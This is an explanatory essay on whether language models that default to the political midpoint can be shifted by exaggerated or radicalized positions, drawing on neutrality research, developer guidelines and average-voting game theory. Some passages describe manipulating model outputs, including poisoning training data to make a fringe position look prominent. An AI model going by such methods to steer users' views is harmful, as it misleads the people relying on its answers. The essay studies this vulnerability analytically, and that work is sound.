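# Can AI models that seek the political middle be manipulated by extreme positions?

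## What a midpoint default is and why it might be manipulated

People often ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for a sensible policy on a divisive issue. Suppose the minimum wage somewhere is $12 an hour. Employers' groups want to leave it there, trade unions want $20, and these two proposals dominate the news. A user asks a model what a sensible minimum wage would be. The model summarizes the arguments on each side and suggests about $16.

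The $16 looks moderate and may be a good answer, but it came only from the two proposals. If a left-wing movement draws enough attention to a demand for $30, the midpoint between the most prominent proposals rises to $21, more than the unions originally asked for. If instead a right-wing campaign to abolish the minimum wage gets the same attention while the unions stay at $20, the midpoint falls to $10, a pay cut that the employers' groups never requested. The midpoint moves in both cases even though nothing about jobs, prices or poverty has changed.

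A *midpoint default* is a model's habit, or trained target, of answering from halfway between the prominent positions on a question. Developers can aim for something like it. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave the highest reward to responses midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer, though this midpoint concerned framing more than policy. The *reference set* is all the positions used to work out a middle or a balance, and the *poles* are the two outermost positions in that set. At the start of the wage example, the reference set holds $12 and $20, and both are poles. If a think tank proposed $17, its proposal would join the set without becoming a pole, and the midpoint between the poles would stay at $16.

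*Asymmetric polarization* occurs when two political sides grow further apart mainly because one of them moves. It can be either side.

### Four behaviours that people call neutral

"Neutral" covers at least four things a model might do with the wage question, and only one of them has a midpoint in it.

The model can take a middle stance and recommend $16. This is the behaviour that a new extreme position can shift. Its neutrality is also doubtful, since people who want $12 and people who want $20 both disagree with it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five forms of bias, one of which is a model presenting political opinions as its own. A plain recommendation of $16 would presumably count as this form.

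A model can instead describe both sides and recommend nothing. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposes surveying people on each side of a dispute and asking whether an answer fairly includes their view, given that it includes other views too. The best answer is the one with the highest approval rate from its least satisfied side. A text that 70% of each side accepts would beat one that 90% of one side and 40% of the other accept. This method doesn't use a midpoint, so if the unions raise their demand from $20 to $30, a fair description changes only by reporting the new demand.

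Describing the sides also has a weakness, because someone has to decide which ones to include. If the minimum wage answer includes the campaign for abolition, the range runs from $0 to $20 and the current $12 looks rather generous, whereas without that campaign $12 is the low end. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that have consequences for many people. He calls this choice a vulnerability because an adversary could make a position appear much more widely held than it is, perhaps by poisoning the model's training data. He also thinks it practical to consider only a few groups, perhaps three to five, so adding one might displace another. OpenAI has the same difficulty when it counts omitting perspectives as bias where several "legitimate" viewpoints exist, since someone must decide which viewpoints are legitimate.

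Another behaviour, called *even-handedness*, is treating matching requests alike. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on the same topics from opposing political perspectives. A grader model checks whether both responses show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It separately scores whether the model acknowledges opposing views and whether it refuses. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, but only 46% of its responses acknowledged an opposing perspective. A model can write one good essay arguing for $12 and another arguing for $20 without mentioning the other side in either.

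Even-handedness doesn't depend on a midpoint, so a model that helps the unions argue for $30 as ably as it helped them argue for $20 has not moved towards their demand. But the pairs can still be chosen badly. Phan and colleagues match Obama with Reagan and gun control with Second Amendment rights, and somebody had to judge that these play analogous roles. It isn't obvious whether abolishing the minimum wage is the counterpart of $20 or of $30. A side that has radicalized has an incentive to say that its new demand deserves the same treatment as its opponents' older, milder one.

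Finally, the model can decline to answer. This leaves no midpoint to move, but someone might still get it to avoid a settled question by making that question look contested. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for "professional reticence" about Claude's own opinions on hot-button issues but lets it discuss the arguments. Anthropic also treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty.

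Developers' instructions do not always distinguish between these behaviours. For example, Anthropic has trained its models to answer so that nobody could identify them as conservative or liberal. A model could do that by describing the competing views, declining to give an opinion or taking a middle position. If it takes a middle position, its answer depends on what counts as conservative and liberal at the time.

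### Why none of them is fully neutral

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no AI system can be completely neutral, in the sense of favouring no political viewpoint over another. Several of their reasons apply to the wage question. No point on the political spectrum is neutral, because moderate views are also a political position, so $16 favours the people who want $16. Silence favours whichever side is already stronger, which here is the employers' groups, who win if the law stays at $12. The ideal of neutrality puts values such as tolerance and civility ahead of others. Nobody could confirm that a system was neutral, since the consequences of an answer are uncertain and intentions are hard to see. They also give technical reasons, including slanted training data and the randomness of model output, which means that a model could be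 neutral on average and still lean in a particular reply.

These reasons differ in strength. Because intentions are hard to see, neutrality is hard to prove, but it may still exist. Fisher and colleagues also allow that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible for people who already accept values such as tolerance. It only forbids justifying political principles by claiming that one idea of the good life is better than others.

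Their practical conclusion is milder than their title. They draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and set out eight techniques for approximating it, each with drawbacks. Four apply to a single response: refusing, giving related information that avoids the question, presenting all reasonable viewpoints, and labelling the response as biased. Three apply to a whole system, such as giving consistent responses whoever is asking. The last applies to the market, where many models with different leanings could balance each other out.

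The paper's eight techniques do not include answering from the middle. The closest is presenting all reasonable viewpoints, which the paper calls "reasonable pluralism". The paper concedes that people will fight over what counts as reasonable and that equal space can make a weak view look as credible as a strong one. It compares the techniques on utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency. How easily an outsider could shift the output should be a separate criterion, because a technique could treat every viewpoint impartially when tested and still be easy to manipulate.

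### The argument to moderation

The argument to moderation, also known as the middle ground fallacy, is the mistake of assuming that the truth or the best solution lies between two opposing positions. For example, if one person says the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066 and another says 1966, the midpoint, 1516, is still wrong. A middle position may be correct, and compromise is often wise, but a position isn't correct just because it is in the middle.

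Committing this fallacy and being open to manipulation are separate faults in a midpoint default. The fallacy lies in the reason for accepting an answer, whereas a default is open to manipulation if somebody could change its answer by changing the positions around it and leaving the facts alone. Let A(P, E) be the model's answer, where P is the reference set and E is the evidence. The answer is movable if changing P while holding E fixed changes A. It is correct if A agrees with what E supports, however the model reached it.

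A method that picks the midpoint can be manipulated even when its answer is correct or its reasoning is sound. If good economic research really did favour $16, the model in the example was right by luck, and it will be wrong next month when the demand for $30 becomes prominent. A mediator who splits the difference in a pay dispute commits no fallacy, because she claims only that both parties can live with the middle, not that it is true. The party that opens with an inflated demand still gains from her method. Conversely, a model that always answered from halfway between two parties' platforms of the year 2000 would be reasoning badly, but neither party could shift its answers by changing its platform now.

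New positions sometimes come with new arguments, though, and a model should respond to those. If the $30 movement produces a careful study of living costs, then E has changed too, and a higher answer may be right. On questions of value, what people want is arguably part of the evidence, so a public that has come to care more about low pay gives some reason to answer differently. But a midpoint between poles doesn't reflect how many people hold each position or why. It depends only on the positions, so a new demand moves it equally far whether a million new people support it or a good press office promotes it.

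### The argument in four premises

The worry about manipulation rests on these claims:

1. On a contested question, the model answers from the middle between the prominent positions.
2. Where that middle lies depends on where the poles lie.
3. An actor can get a new, more extreme position counted as a pole at a cost it is willing to bear.
4. When one side sincerely radicalizes, its new position moves the middle in the same way.

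If the first three claims hold, an actor can shift a model's answers on purpose. The obvious method is *exaggeration*, stating a more extreme position than one wants in order to move the outcome. For example, a union that wants $20 asks for $30, or an employers' group that would be content with $12 calls for abolition. If the first two claims and the fourth hold, asymmetric polarization shifts the answers even though nobody tried to influence a model. "Manipulation" doesn't describe that case very well, but the user still gets the same altered answer.

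Any of these claims could turn out false. Whether models answer from the middle has to be tested, and a model that only describes the dispute has no middle stance to shift. A point halfway between the outermost positions depends on them by definition, but some other ways of finding a middle depend on them much less. Opponents can also respond with an extreme demand of their own. If the employers' groups answer the demand for $30 by asking for $2, the halfway point returns to $16, though the argument becomes nastier.

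The hardest part for a deliberate manipulator is probably getting the new extreme position counted. Anybody can post a demand for a minimum wage of $90 an hour, but posting it isn't enough to sway a model that bases its middle on prominent positions. The demand has to become prominent, or at least look prominent to the model, and that takes money, effort or credibility. Exaggerating may also drive away supporters who liked $20 but are alarmed by $30. Poisoning the training data, which Stray mentions, might avoid some of that loss, since the public would not have to see the demand.

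A party whose views sincerely become more extreme avoids most of this expense. A major party is already in the reference set, and the press will cover whatever it demands next. If its members come to support a $30 minimum wage, or no minimum wage, they don't need to fake popularity or pretend to hold the view. So even someone who doubts that a deliberate campaign would be worth the expense has reason to take unintended shifts in the midpoint seriously.

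## Whether language models settle on the middle

The first premise requires a model to answer contested questions from the midpoint between the prominent positions. Researchers have deliberately built one model that does something close to this, and its training shows where a midpoint can come from. The evidence is less direct for the models most people use, because a model can look centrist without taking the midpoint. It might instead favor the status quo, describe both sides without choosing, or give left-wing answers on some issues and right-wing answers on others.

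### A midpoint built on purpose

Phan and colleagues, most of them at the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, call their method Political Consistency Training. They started with the roughly one thousand entries in Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and had a language model pick about 500 with a clear left and right side in American or Western politics. Each topic became an open request such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi".

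Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, then wrote two sample answers to every request. For the left-leaning sample, the researchers told Gemini that it was secretly a left-wing activist who had to look neutral, avoid false claims and still win the reader over. They used the same instructions for the right-leaning sample, with the sides swapped. The researchers call these samples anchors because they fix the two ends of a scale.

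The model being trained was Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It wrote answers to the requests, and Gemini then compared each answer with the two anchors and scored it from 1 to 5. A 1 meant that the answer was about as left-wing as the left anchor, a 3 that it was balanced between the two, and a 5 that it was about as right-wing as the right anchor. An answer earned four points for a score of 3, two for a 2 or a 4, and one for a 1 or a 5. Reinforcement learning then made the model more likely to write the kinds of answers that earned more points.

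A model could collect those four points by saying nothing of interest. To prevent this, the judge also scored whether the answer reached a real conclusion, and the training multiplied the two results. The total reward worked out like this:

| Slant of the answer | No evaluation at all | Empty conclusion | Real conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As strong as an anchor (1 or 5) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Milder than an anchor (2 or 4) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
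| Balanced (3) | 0 | 4 | 12 |

A mildly slanted answer that reaches a verdict therefore scores higher than a perfectly balanced one that ends by calling the issue complex. Another 500 training prompts asked how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position is, and answers to these were scored only on helpfulness. The grading instructions include an example of unhelpful writing about Reagan's tax reform that ends with "the truth likely lies somewhere in between", and an answer like that loses points. So the method rewards answers that slant toward neither side, but it penalizes saying that the truth lies in the middle, at least when the user has asked for one side's case.

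The test used 50 pairs of left-coded and right-coded topics, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. After training, sentiment consistency, which measures how alike the tone and framing are across a pair, rose from 20.9% to 61.5%. Helpfulness consistency, which measures how fully the model does what each prompt asks, rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best commercial model in the comparison, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6% on the two measures. Other judges gave lower sentiment scores, including one that gave the trained model only 45.2%, but the trained model still had the best average under all four judges.

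These scores show that the model treats the two sides more alike, but they don't measure whether it has moved to the middle on policy. A separate test had it choose between pairs of US policy proposals, then placed it on an axis with 38 politicians and party platforms, whose preferences another language model had simulated. Joe Biden scored -9.4 and Mitt Romney +9.5. Training on tone evidently affected policy choices too, moving Qwen3-14B from -8.1 to -5.0. That is closer to the centre but still on the Democratic side, and the same score as Claude Opus 4.7.

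Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if the anchors are lopsided, the model will be trained to treat a skewed position as balanced. For example, if Gemini wrote a strongly left-wing anchor and a mildly right-wing one, an answer halfway between them would lean left and still earn full marks.

The researchers audited four models as possible anchor writers. In 55.4% of GPT-5.5's pairs, the left and right samples were hard or impossible to tell apart, while 97.6% of Gemini's pairs were usable. But the researchers checked only whether each sample leaned the right way and whether the two differed enough. They didn't check whether the two leaned equally far, which affects where the midpoint falls.

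The other weakness is that the midpoint on an issue may not be what people would agree on. The researchers suggest that developers might instead aim for the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group of people who deliberate and then recommend a policy.

Such a model is difficult to manipulate because Gemini writes the anchors, under an instruction not to show extreme activism, rather than drawing them from party platforms or the news. If the unions in the wage example raised their demand from $20 to $30 next month, a model that had already finished this training would not change. The new demand could matter only at the next round of training, and only if it had become so familiar that Gemini or its successor included it in an ordinary left-leaning answer. A party that radicalizes over several years might make a demand that familiar, but a short publicity campaign probably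 wouldn't.

### Models that vote with the centre

For models without this training, researchers must infer a political position from the models' choices. The best evidence of centrism comes from Switzerland, where citizens vote on federal proposals several times a year. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compares how models answer a political questionnaire with how they vote on real referenda.

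Barmettler gave 66 models the Smartvote questionnaire, which Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views. The study compared the models' answers with those of 184 elected members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament. The models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens, and less with parties further to the right. Many earlier studies also found a left-of-centre lean.

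He then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026 and asked for a yes or no vote on each. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused 98% of the time in the main version of the test. The votes of the other eight agreed most with parties in the middle. On the questionnaire, these eight had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party, but on the referenda they agreed with the Centre 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. A model's position on the questionnaire also didn't predict how it would vote.

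A model that votes like a centrist party isn't necessarily choosing a midpoint. A referendum offers no halfway option, and the summaries in the main version of the test didn't include either camp's arguments, so the models had no opposing positions to find a midpoint between. When Barmettler supplied the full booklets, with arguments for and against, most votes stayed the same. Depending on the model, 81% to 96% of answers agreed across the three versions of the test. Grok 4.20 was the exception, voting yes on 6% of proposals with the short summary and on 25% with the full text.

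Barmettler's favoured explanation is that left-wing parties support change more often than other parties do. A model that rejects more proposals once they become concrete will therefore agree less with those parties without having moved to the right. Grok, which voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals, and Mistral Large, which voted yes on 8, fit this description very well. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive choice and 94% of those where yes was the conservative one.

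A model like that defaults to the status quo. It would presumably answer $12 to the wage question whether the unions wanted $20 or $30, so an extreme demand could not move its answer, although that answer would still suit the employers' groups. But the other six models said yes about half the time, so a general dislike of change doesn't explain their centrism as easily.

Memorized results might explain why the models look centrist. GPT-5.4 voted with the eventual winners on 97.9% of the proposals, and it may have learned many of the results from its training data. Barmettler found no significant drop in such matches for votes held after a model's release, although two of the models he reports on had only eight later votes each. He also argues that memorized results could not explain why the models agree with the centrist parties in particular. This argument seems too quick, because a model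 that repeats past results will also look centrist if the Centre party is usually on the winning side, as a party in the middle of a parliament often is.

### Balanced text and softened language

People rarely ask a chatbot for a bare yes or no. When models can write freely, the typical result is an overview.

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The raw version only continues text, while the aligned version has had alignment training, which turns a raw model into an assistant. Both received the same 84 unfinished sentences. The raw model took whichever side the wording brought up. It continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and it completed a sentence about abortion access with "a right, not a privilege". The aligned version described Medicare for All and neutrally summarized the main arguments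 on abortion.

Tam also used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the aligned model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. Along that direction, the aligned model's scores covered a much narrower range than the raw model's, about 0.4 compared with about 1.75. But Tam warns that the raw model's scores can't safely be read as left or right, because the direction came from the aligned model. The changes in the text itself are easier to interpret.

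On these prompts, alignment training taught the model to list perspectives but not to recommend a compromise, so there is no middle stance for anyone to shift. The habit extends beyond politics. When asked how best to cook a steak, the aligned model began by calling it "a matter of personal preference". One small model from 2024 is weak evidence about today's systems, though many people who have asked a chatbot about abortion will recognize the style.

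In a related pattern, newer models sometimes soften a party's rhetoric when they report its positions. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash short passages on the positions of German and Dutch parties in the 2025 elections, and asked each model what a given party thought about an issue. Three smaller models judged the answers. Impartiality scores averaged around 98% and were lowest on the item that checked whether an answer had softened the party's rhetoric.

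In the German test, the models appeared to pull party language "toward a neutral register". The far-right AfD lost the most and the centre-left SPD the least, while the far-left Die Linke also stood out. When the researchers replaced party names with neutral labels, the AfD's score improved more than any other party's, which suggests the models had been reacting partly to the name.

This finding calls for some caution. The judges agreed with one another much less about softening than about the other items on impartiality. In the Dutch test, the effect appeared only when the models answered in English, and it was half as strong. The researchers had also rewritten the party passages, which made them longer and more intense, so a model that toned them down may sometimes have been undoing the rewrite.

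Even if the softening is real, it concerns tone, and a model can report a demand for a $30 minimum wage in calm language without changing the number. Peters and colleagues suggest that the models have an implicit neutral register and that the SPD happens to be closest to it. If so, the reference point comes from training rather than from the parties named in the question, and a party could not immediately shift it by using stronger language.

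The same study includes a small test of how models handle two conflicting positions. The researchers added a passage from an opposing party, so that one party seemed to hold both views. In the German test, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6 Flash often went with whichever passage came first, and Claude mentioned both without covering either fully. The models tended to merge the passages into a single position only for two newer parties, the German BSW and the Dutch BBB. So they didn't usually settle on a middle position, though working out what a party believes is a different task from recommending a policy.

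### Leans, test formats and offsetting extremes

Many studies don't find models in the middle. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements, to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. They used 14 languages and 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other details for each setup. On average, most models landed on the economic left and the socially libertarian side. Their positions shifted considerably with the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format, and also shifted when a model had to reason in free text before choosing.

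A score near the centre of the political compass doesn't necessarily show that a model is moderate. In the study's design, random guessing averages out to the exact centre, and so does always picking the first option. The smallest models scored near the centre, most likely because their answers had little to do with the content of the statements. The centre is also a questionable measure of moderation because the test dates from 2001 and its scoring has hardly changed. A model that tracked the midpoint of current politics could drift away from the compass's centre as the parties moved, while one that never updated its views could stay there indefinitely.

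Tam suggests that the format of political tests may explain the left lean that other researchers report. Most tests make a model agree or disagree, so it can't give the balanced overview it otherwise would, and its forced answers may happen to match positions scored as progressive. This may partly explain the lean, but the Swiss referenda also forced a choice, and the models' answers to those were centrist. Barmettler suspects that the results differ because of the questions, since a model may endorse a progressive principle in the abstract but reject the bill that would put it into practice.

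A model's positions can also average out to the middle when many of them are strong. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 31 models vote on bills from the US Congress and answer 46 policy questions from a national survey of 60,000 voters in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*. The models fell between the two parties in Congress on the main partisan dimension, but compared with ordinary voters, they most resembled strong Democrats. Whether a model counts as moderate thus depends partly on the people it is compared with, which is again the reference set problem.

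The averages also hid large differences between topics. Mistral Nemo gave strongly liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion and strongly conservative ones on gun control and policing. Llama gave conservative answers on abortion, and Grok did on climate. The survey questions allowed only support or opposition, so mild opinions could not be told apart from strong ones, and "extreme" in the paper's title may overstate the results a little. However, voters faced the same questions, and many gave equally mixed answers.

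These results matter for the premise because a model with offsetting views isn't taking the middle on any particular question. If it supports a $20 minimum wage and tougher policing, it will score as a moderate overall. A new demand for a $30 minimum wage gives it no reason to change its answer, because it didn't arrive at $20 by finding a midpoint between the extremes. All 31 models are now old, and newer ones may well be different, but a moderate average doesn't imply moderate answers in any model.

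### What developers ask for

Developers' published standards for political answers mostly steer models away from a middle position. OpenAI and Anthropic both discourage their models from volunteering political opinions, and Anthropic's test of even-handedness measures equal treatment, not whether a model takes a middle stance.

Anthropic also puts political instructions into the text that Claude receives before every conversation on its website. Phan and colleagues reproduce the version for Claude Opus 4.7, which contains no instruction to find a compromise. If a user wants a case for some position, the model should give the best case its defenders would make, then close with opposing perspectives or empirical disputes. If a user wants the model's own view on a live political controversy, it can decline and give "a fair and accurate overview of existing positions".

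In practice, these instructions make answers more balanced by adding the other side. The researchers found that adding them raised Claude's sentiment consistency from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered its helpfulness consistency from 64.3% to 52.4%, because many answers that had been fully helpful became only partly so.

The model should give an accurate overview and mention empirical disputes, but the instructions don't specify how much space or credence to give a position that the evidence contradicts. The model should also present opposing perspectives, even after arguing for a position it agrees with. Anthropic's even-handedness test has a similar difficulty because the grader checks whether both answers in a pair offer evidence of comparable strength. If the research on a question favours one side, an honest pair of answers might have to fail the test.

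OpenAI's rulebook for its models, the Model Spec, places its neutrality goals under the heading "Seek the truth together", which at least names truth as the aim. Phan and colleagues say their method leaves consensus positions alone and targets only the contested gap between left and right framings. Their judge's criteria for a good answer also include specific evidence. But the reward for balance depends on where the answer falls between the left and right anchors, not on which anchor the evidence supports better.

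### How far the premise holds

The clearest example of a language model that settles on the middle is one trained with Political Consistency Training, though mainly in the slant of its open-ended answers. It is a single research model with 14 billion parameters, and another model wrote its political poles in advance. The big commercial chatbots fit the description only weakly. They tend to describe the dispute when they can write freely, as their developers want. When forced to choose, they lean left on some tests and vote with centrist parties on others, but they could do either without looking for a halfway point.

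Commercial chatbots may still pick a midpoint when a user insists on a single figure. If a user replies to a balanced overview of the minimum wage with "just give me a number," describing both sides again won't answer the request, and the quantity requested has a midpoint. None of the studies above asked models for a number. They had models agree or disagree, choose between two policies, write essays or report what parties think.

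A simple experiment could test whether a model settles on the middle. A researcher could ask it the wage question many times, always saying that employers' groups want $12, but saying in half the trials that the unions want $20 and in the other half that they want $30. The research on wages and jobs would be the same in every trial. If the average answer rose from about $16 to about $21, the model would have a midpoint default in the full sense. If the average did not change, the unions would have gained nothing by asking for more. A smaller rise would be harder to interpret, because the model might reasonably treat the unions' demand as information about living costs, or the number 30 might influence it merely by appearing in the question.

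No one has run that test on current models, but the most exposed are probably those whose developers train them against left-wing and right-wing samples and keep updating the samples from current politics. Updating keeps the model's idea of the left and the right from becoming outdated, but it would also let a party that has moved change what the model treats as balanced.

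## How much the midpoint moves when one side moves

When a model does have a midpoint default, simple arithmetic shows how far one side can push its answer. If the two poles are *a* and *b*, the midpoint is

m = (a + b) / 2

If one side moves its position by an amount d, the midpoint moves by d/2 in the same direction, and so does the answer of a model that picks the midpoint. This shift has no upper limit, and the hundredth extra dollar moves the midpoint as much as the first.

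Suppose one side proposes a minimum wage of $8 and the other proposes $16. The midpoint is $12. If the higher side raises its proposal to $24 and the lower side stays at $8, the midpoint rises to $16, so the "compromise" is now the higher side's original proposal. Likewise, if the lower side drops to $0 and the higher side stays at $16, the midpoint falls to $8, the lower side's original proposal.

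For a side to move the midpoint to its own original position, it has to move away from its opponent by the whole distance between them. If the sides start at $8 and $16, that takes an extra $8, which is easy to notice. If they start at $11.50 and $12.50, it takes only $1, which hardly anyone would notice. The tactic is therefore easiest to hide when the two sides nearly agree, though there is also less to gain.

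### Averaging more than two positions

A model might average more than two proposals. The mean of $8, $10, $12, $14 and $16 is $12. If the highest proposal rises to $24, the mean rises to $13.60. The same $8 increase that moved the midpoint of two proposals by $4 moves this mean by $1.60, because each proposal has a fifth of the weight. To raise the mean to $16, the high side would have to ask for $36.

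So averaging reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If the model instead goes halfway between the lowest and highest proposals, the effect isn't reduced, and its answer still moves from $12 to $16. The effect on an average also depends on the weights. If one demand is so famous that it gets 40% of the weight, every extra dollar in it moves the answer by 40 cents.

*Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) quotes Francis Galton's 1907 complaint that averaging gives voting power to cranks "in proportion to their crankiness". One of Galton's examples, according to *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, was a jury setting damages. A juror who wants a ruinous award raises the average more than one who wants slightly more than everyone else.

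### Why exaggerating pays

Galton's crank may be sincere. But someone with moderate aims can use the same pull by pretending to be a crank.

Suppose an actor wants the answer to be t, and the opposing pole is b. It needs to state a position x such that (x + b)/2 = t, which gives

x = 2t − b

A union that wants $14 and faces an employers' group at $10 should therefore ask for $18. The midpoint is then $14, whereas an honest request for $14 would have produced $12. Likewise, if the union is asking for $14, an employers' group that wants $10 should ask for $6. In both cases the best exaggeration overshoots the real target by t − b, the size of the disagreement.

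A side can exaggerate too much. If the union asked for $24 and the employers said $10, the midpoint would be $17, which is too high for a union that worries about job losses above $14. But the union doesn't need to know the employers' position precisely. If it asks for $18 expecting them to say $10, and they say $12, the midpoint is $15 instead of $14, so a $2 error about the employers changes the result by only $1.

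Economists study this problem as average voting, where everyone states a number and the outcome is the mean, sometimes weighted. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, work out the best reply for any number of voters. The voter subtracts the weighted total of everyone else's votes from its target, then divides the result by its own weight. If the answer falls outside the permitted range, the voter chooses the nearest limit. For two voters with equal weight, the formula gives 2t − b, where t is the voter's target and b is the other vote.

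Under their formula, a side has to exaggerate more when its proposal has less influence on the average. In the example with five proposals, suppose the high side wants $14 and the other four stay at $8, $10, $12 and $14. It should ask for $26, because (8 + 10 + 12 + 14 + 26)/5 is $14. In a group of a hundred, nearly everybody would need to state an absurd number, and if the rules forbid absurd numbers, they will state the largest or smallest one allowed. Renault and Trannoy prove that such a vote has a single equilibrium outcome, meaning one that no voter can improve on by changing only their own vote. In that equilibrium, everyone who would have preferred a different outcome votes at one of the two limits.

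### When both sides exaggerate

Once the union asks for $18, the employers' group that wants $10 does best to ask for $2. The union's best reply is $26. The employers would then like to ask for −$6, but a wage can't be negative, so they ask for $0. The union answers with $28 and gets the $14 it wants.

The union wins here because its opponent can't go any lower, while the union can always propose a higher number. The side that wants the larger number has this advantage whenever a quantity has a floor and no ceiling. That side is usually the left on minimum wages, but more often the right on military spending.

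In practice there is some ceiling, since at some point a demand becomes too silly for anyone to count. Suppose it is $24. What happens then depends on where the two real targets lie in the range from $0 to $24, whose centre is $12:

| Low side wants | High side wants | Midpoint if both are honest | What they state | Midpoint if both exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $14 | $12 | $0 and $24 | $12 |
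| $2 | $13 | $7.50 | $0 and $24 | $12 |
| $11 | $23 | $17 | $0 and $24 | $12 |
| $4 | $10 | $7 | $0 and $20 | $10 |
| $14 | $20 | $17 | $4 and $24 | $14 |

The last column follows from Renault and Trannoy's formula, which expresses the outcome as a median. When two actors have equal weight, the outcome is the middle value among their two targets and the centre of the range. If the targets lie on opposite sides of the centre, both actors state positions at the limits of the range, and the midpoint is $12 regardless of how far their targets are from the centre. An observer who sees the answer "$12" learns only that one side wants less than that and the other wants more. If both targets lie on the same side of the centre, the outcome is the target closer to the centre.

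Whoever influences the limits therefore has a lot of power over the outcome. With targets of $10 and $14, raising the ceiling from $24 to $30 moves the centre to $15 and the outcome from $12 to $14, without either side changing its target. Nobody publishes the limits for a chatbot, and they depend on which demands the model treats as serious.

Mutual exaggeration does less damage than one might expect, as long as there are limits on the positions people can take. Renault and Trannoy give an example with four equal voters who want 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two vote 1 and two vote 0, so the outcome is 0.5, which is also the average of what they want. The exaggerations wouldn't cancel out if the voters wanted 1, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. The honest average would then be 0.675, but the strategic outcome would still be 0.5. In a later paper, *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*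 (2011), they calculate that in a large population the strategic outcome differs from the true average by at most about 0.21 of the range. With only two voices, the gap can reach a quarter of the range, or $6 on a scale from $0 to $24. That is a large error for a minimum wage, but it is bounded, whereas two opposed actors would keep escalating if there were no limits.

Renault and Trannoy's 2003 paper recommends averaging for some decisions because majority voting can ignore a minority completely. If most taxpayers care only about Hebrew schools and the rest care only about Arabic schools, a majority vote funds only Hebrew schools, whereas an average gives both groups some influence. Their later paper adds a principle that favours averaging, which is that a decision should stay the same if two people change their minds by equal amounts in opposite directions. An average satisfies this principle,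 but a median generally doesn't, because the median ignores how far away the other opinions are. It is reasonable to want this from a compromise, but it is hard to get without also making exaggeration effective, because exaggerators exploit the same sensitivity to distance.

### Whether people actually do it

These predictions assume that people work out their best reply. Several laboratory experiments have checked, with money at stake.

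De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018), in *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, gave students in Milan positions on a line from 0 to 20 and had each of them choose a number. The outcome was the average of 21 choices, and students earned more the closer it was to their own position. The instructions never mentioned voting or parties. When the students knew how everyone's positions were distributed, 44.4% of their choices were full exaggerations, meaning 0 for someone below 10 or 20 for someone above it, and 8.9% were honest. Students at the extremes exaggerated 58% of the time, compared with 23% for those near the middle. Exaggeration also became more common as students gained experience.

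Louis and colleagues tested groups of five who had to settle on a number between 1 and 100 over 80 rounds. Participants saw one another's preferred numbers and could watch the votes change in real time. Under simple averaging, most votes were at the extremes. The outcomes best fit a blend that gave 77% of the weight to the strategic prediction and 23% to the result of honest voting.

*Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting* (Marchese and Montefiori, 2011) studied votes on how much of a public good to provide. According to Renault and Trannoy, this experiment, unlike some others, found no strong misreporting, and the outcome fell somewhere between the honest and the strategic one.

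Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. French firms pay a training tax but can choose which schools receive the money, so the final split is in effect a weighted average of their choices. Renault and Trannoy report that firms, especially small ones, typically give everything to one institution even though they could split it. This matches the prediction, but small firms might also do it to reduce paperwork.

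Many people seem to exaggerate once they see that it moves an average in their favor. It is less certain that political actors would do so to influence a chatbot. The students in Cyprus could see the effect of a vote within seconds. A union can ask a chatbot the same question before and after a campaign, but it won't easily know whether the campaign or a software update changed the answer. But unions and employers' groups already start with high or low offers when they bargain with each other, so they may exaggerate to a chatbot out of habit.

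### The best case for the midpoint

A respectable defence of splitting the difference is that it minimizes the largest possible error. Suppose the right minimum wage is certain to lie between $8 and $16, and nobody knows anything more about it. An answer of $10 could be $6 too low, but $12 can't be wrong by more than $4, half the distance between the ends. Any other answer risks a larger error.

*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) discusses a case where this reasoning holds, a survey that some people didn't answer. To use invented numbers, suppose 80% of a population answer a yes-or-no question and 60% of those say yes, which is 48% of the population. If all the missing people would have said no, the true share is 48%, and if they would all have said yes, it is 68%. With no information about the missing people, the best guess by this standard is the midpoint, 58%, which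 can't be off by more than 10 percentage points. The paper uses squared errors and compares each guess with the best one possible had the truth been known, but it also arrives at the midpoint.

The two ends of the survey interval, 48% and 68%, follow from the number of people who didn't answer, so nobody picked them to influence the estimate. In a political dispute, someone may have chosen an extreme position to shift the midpoint.

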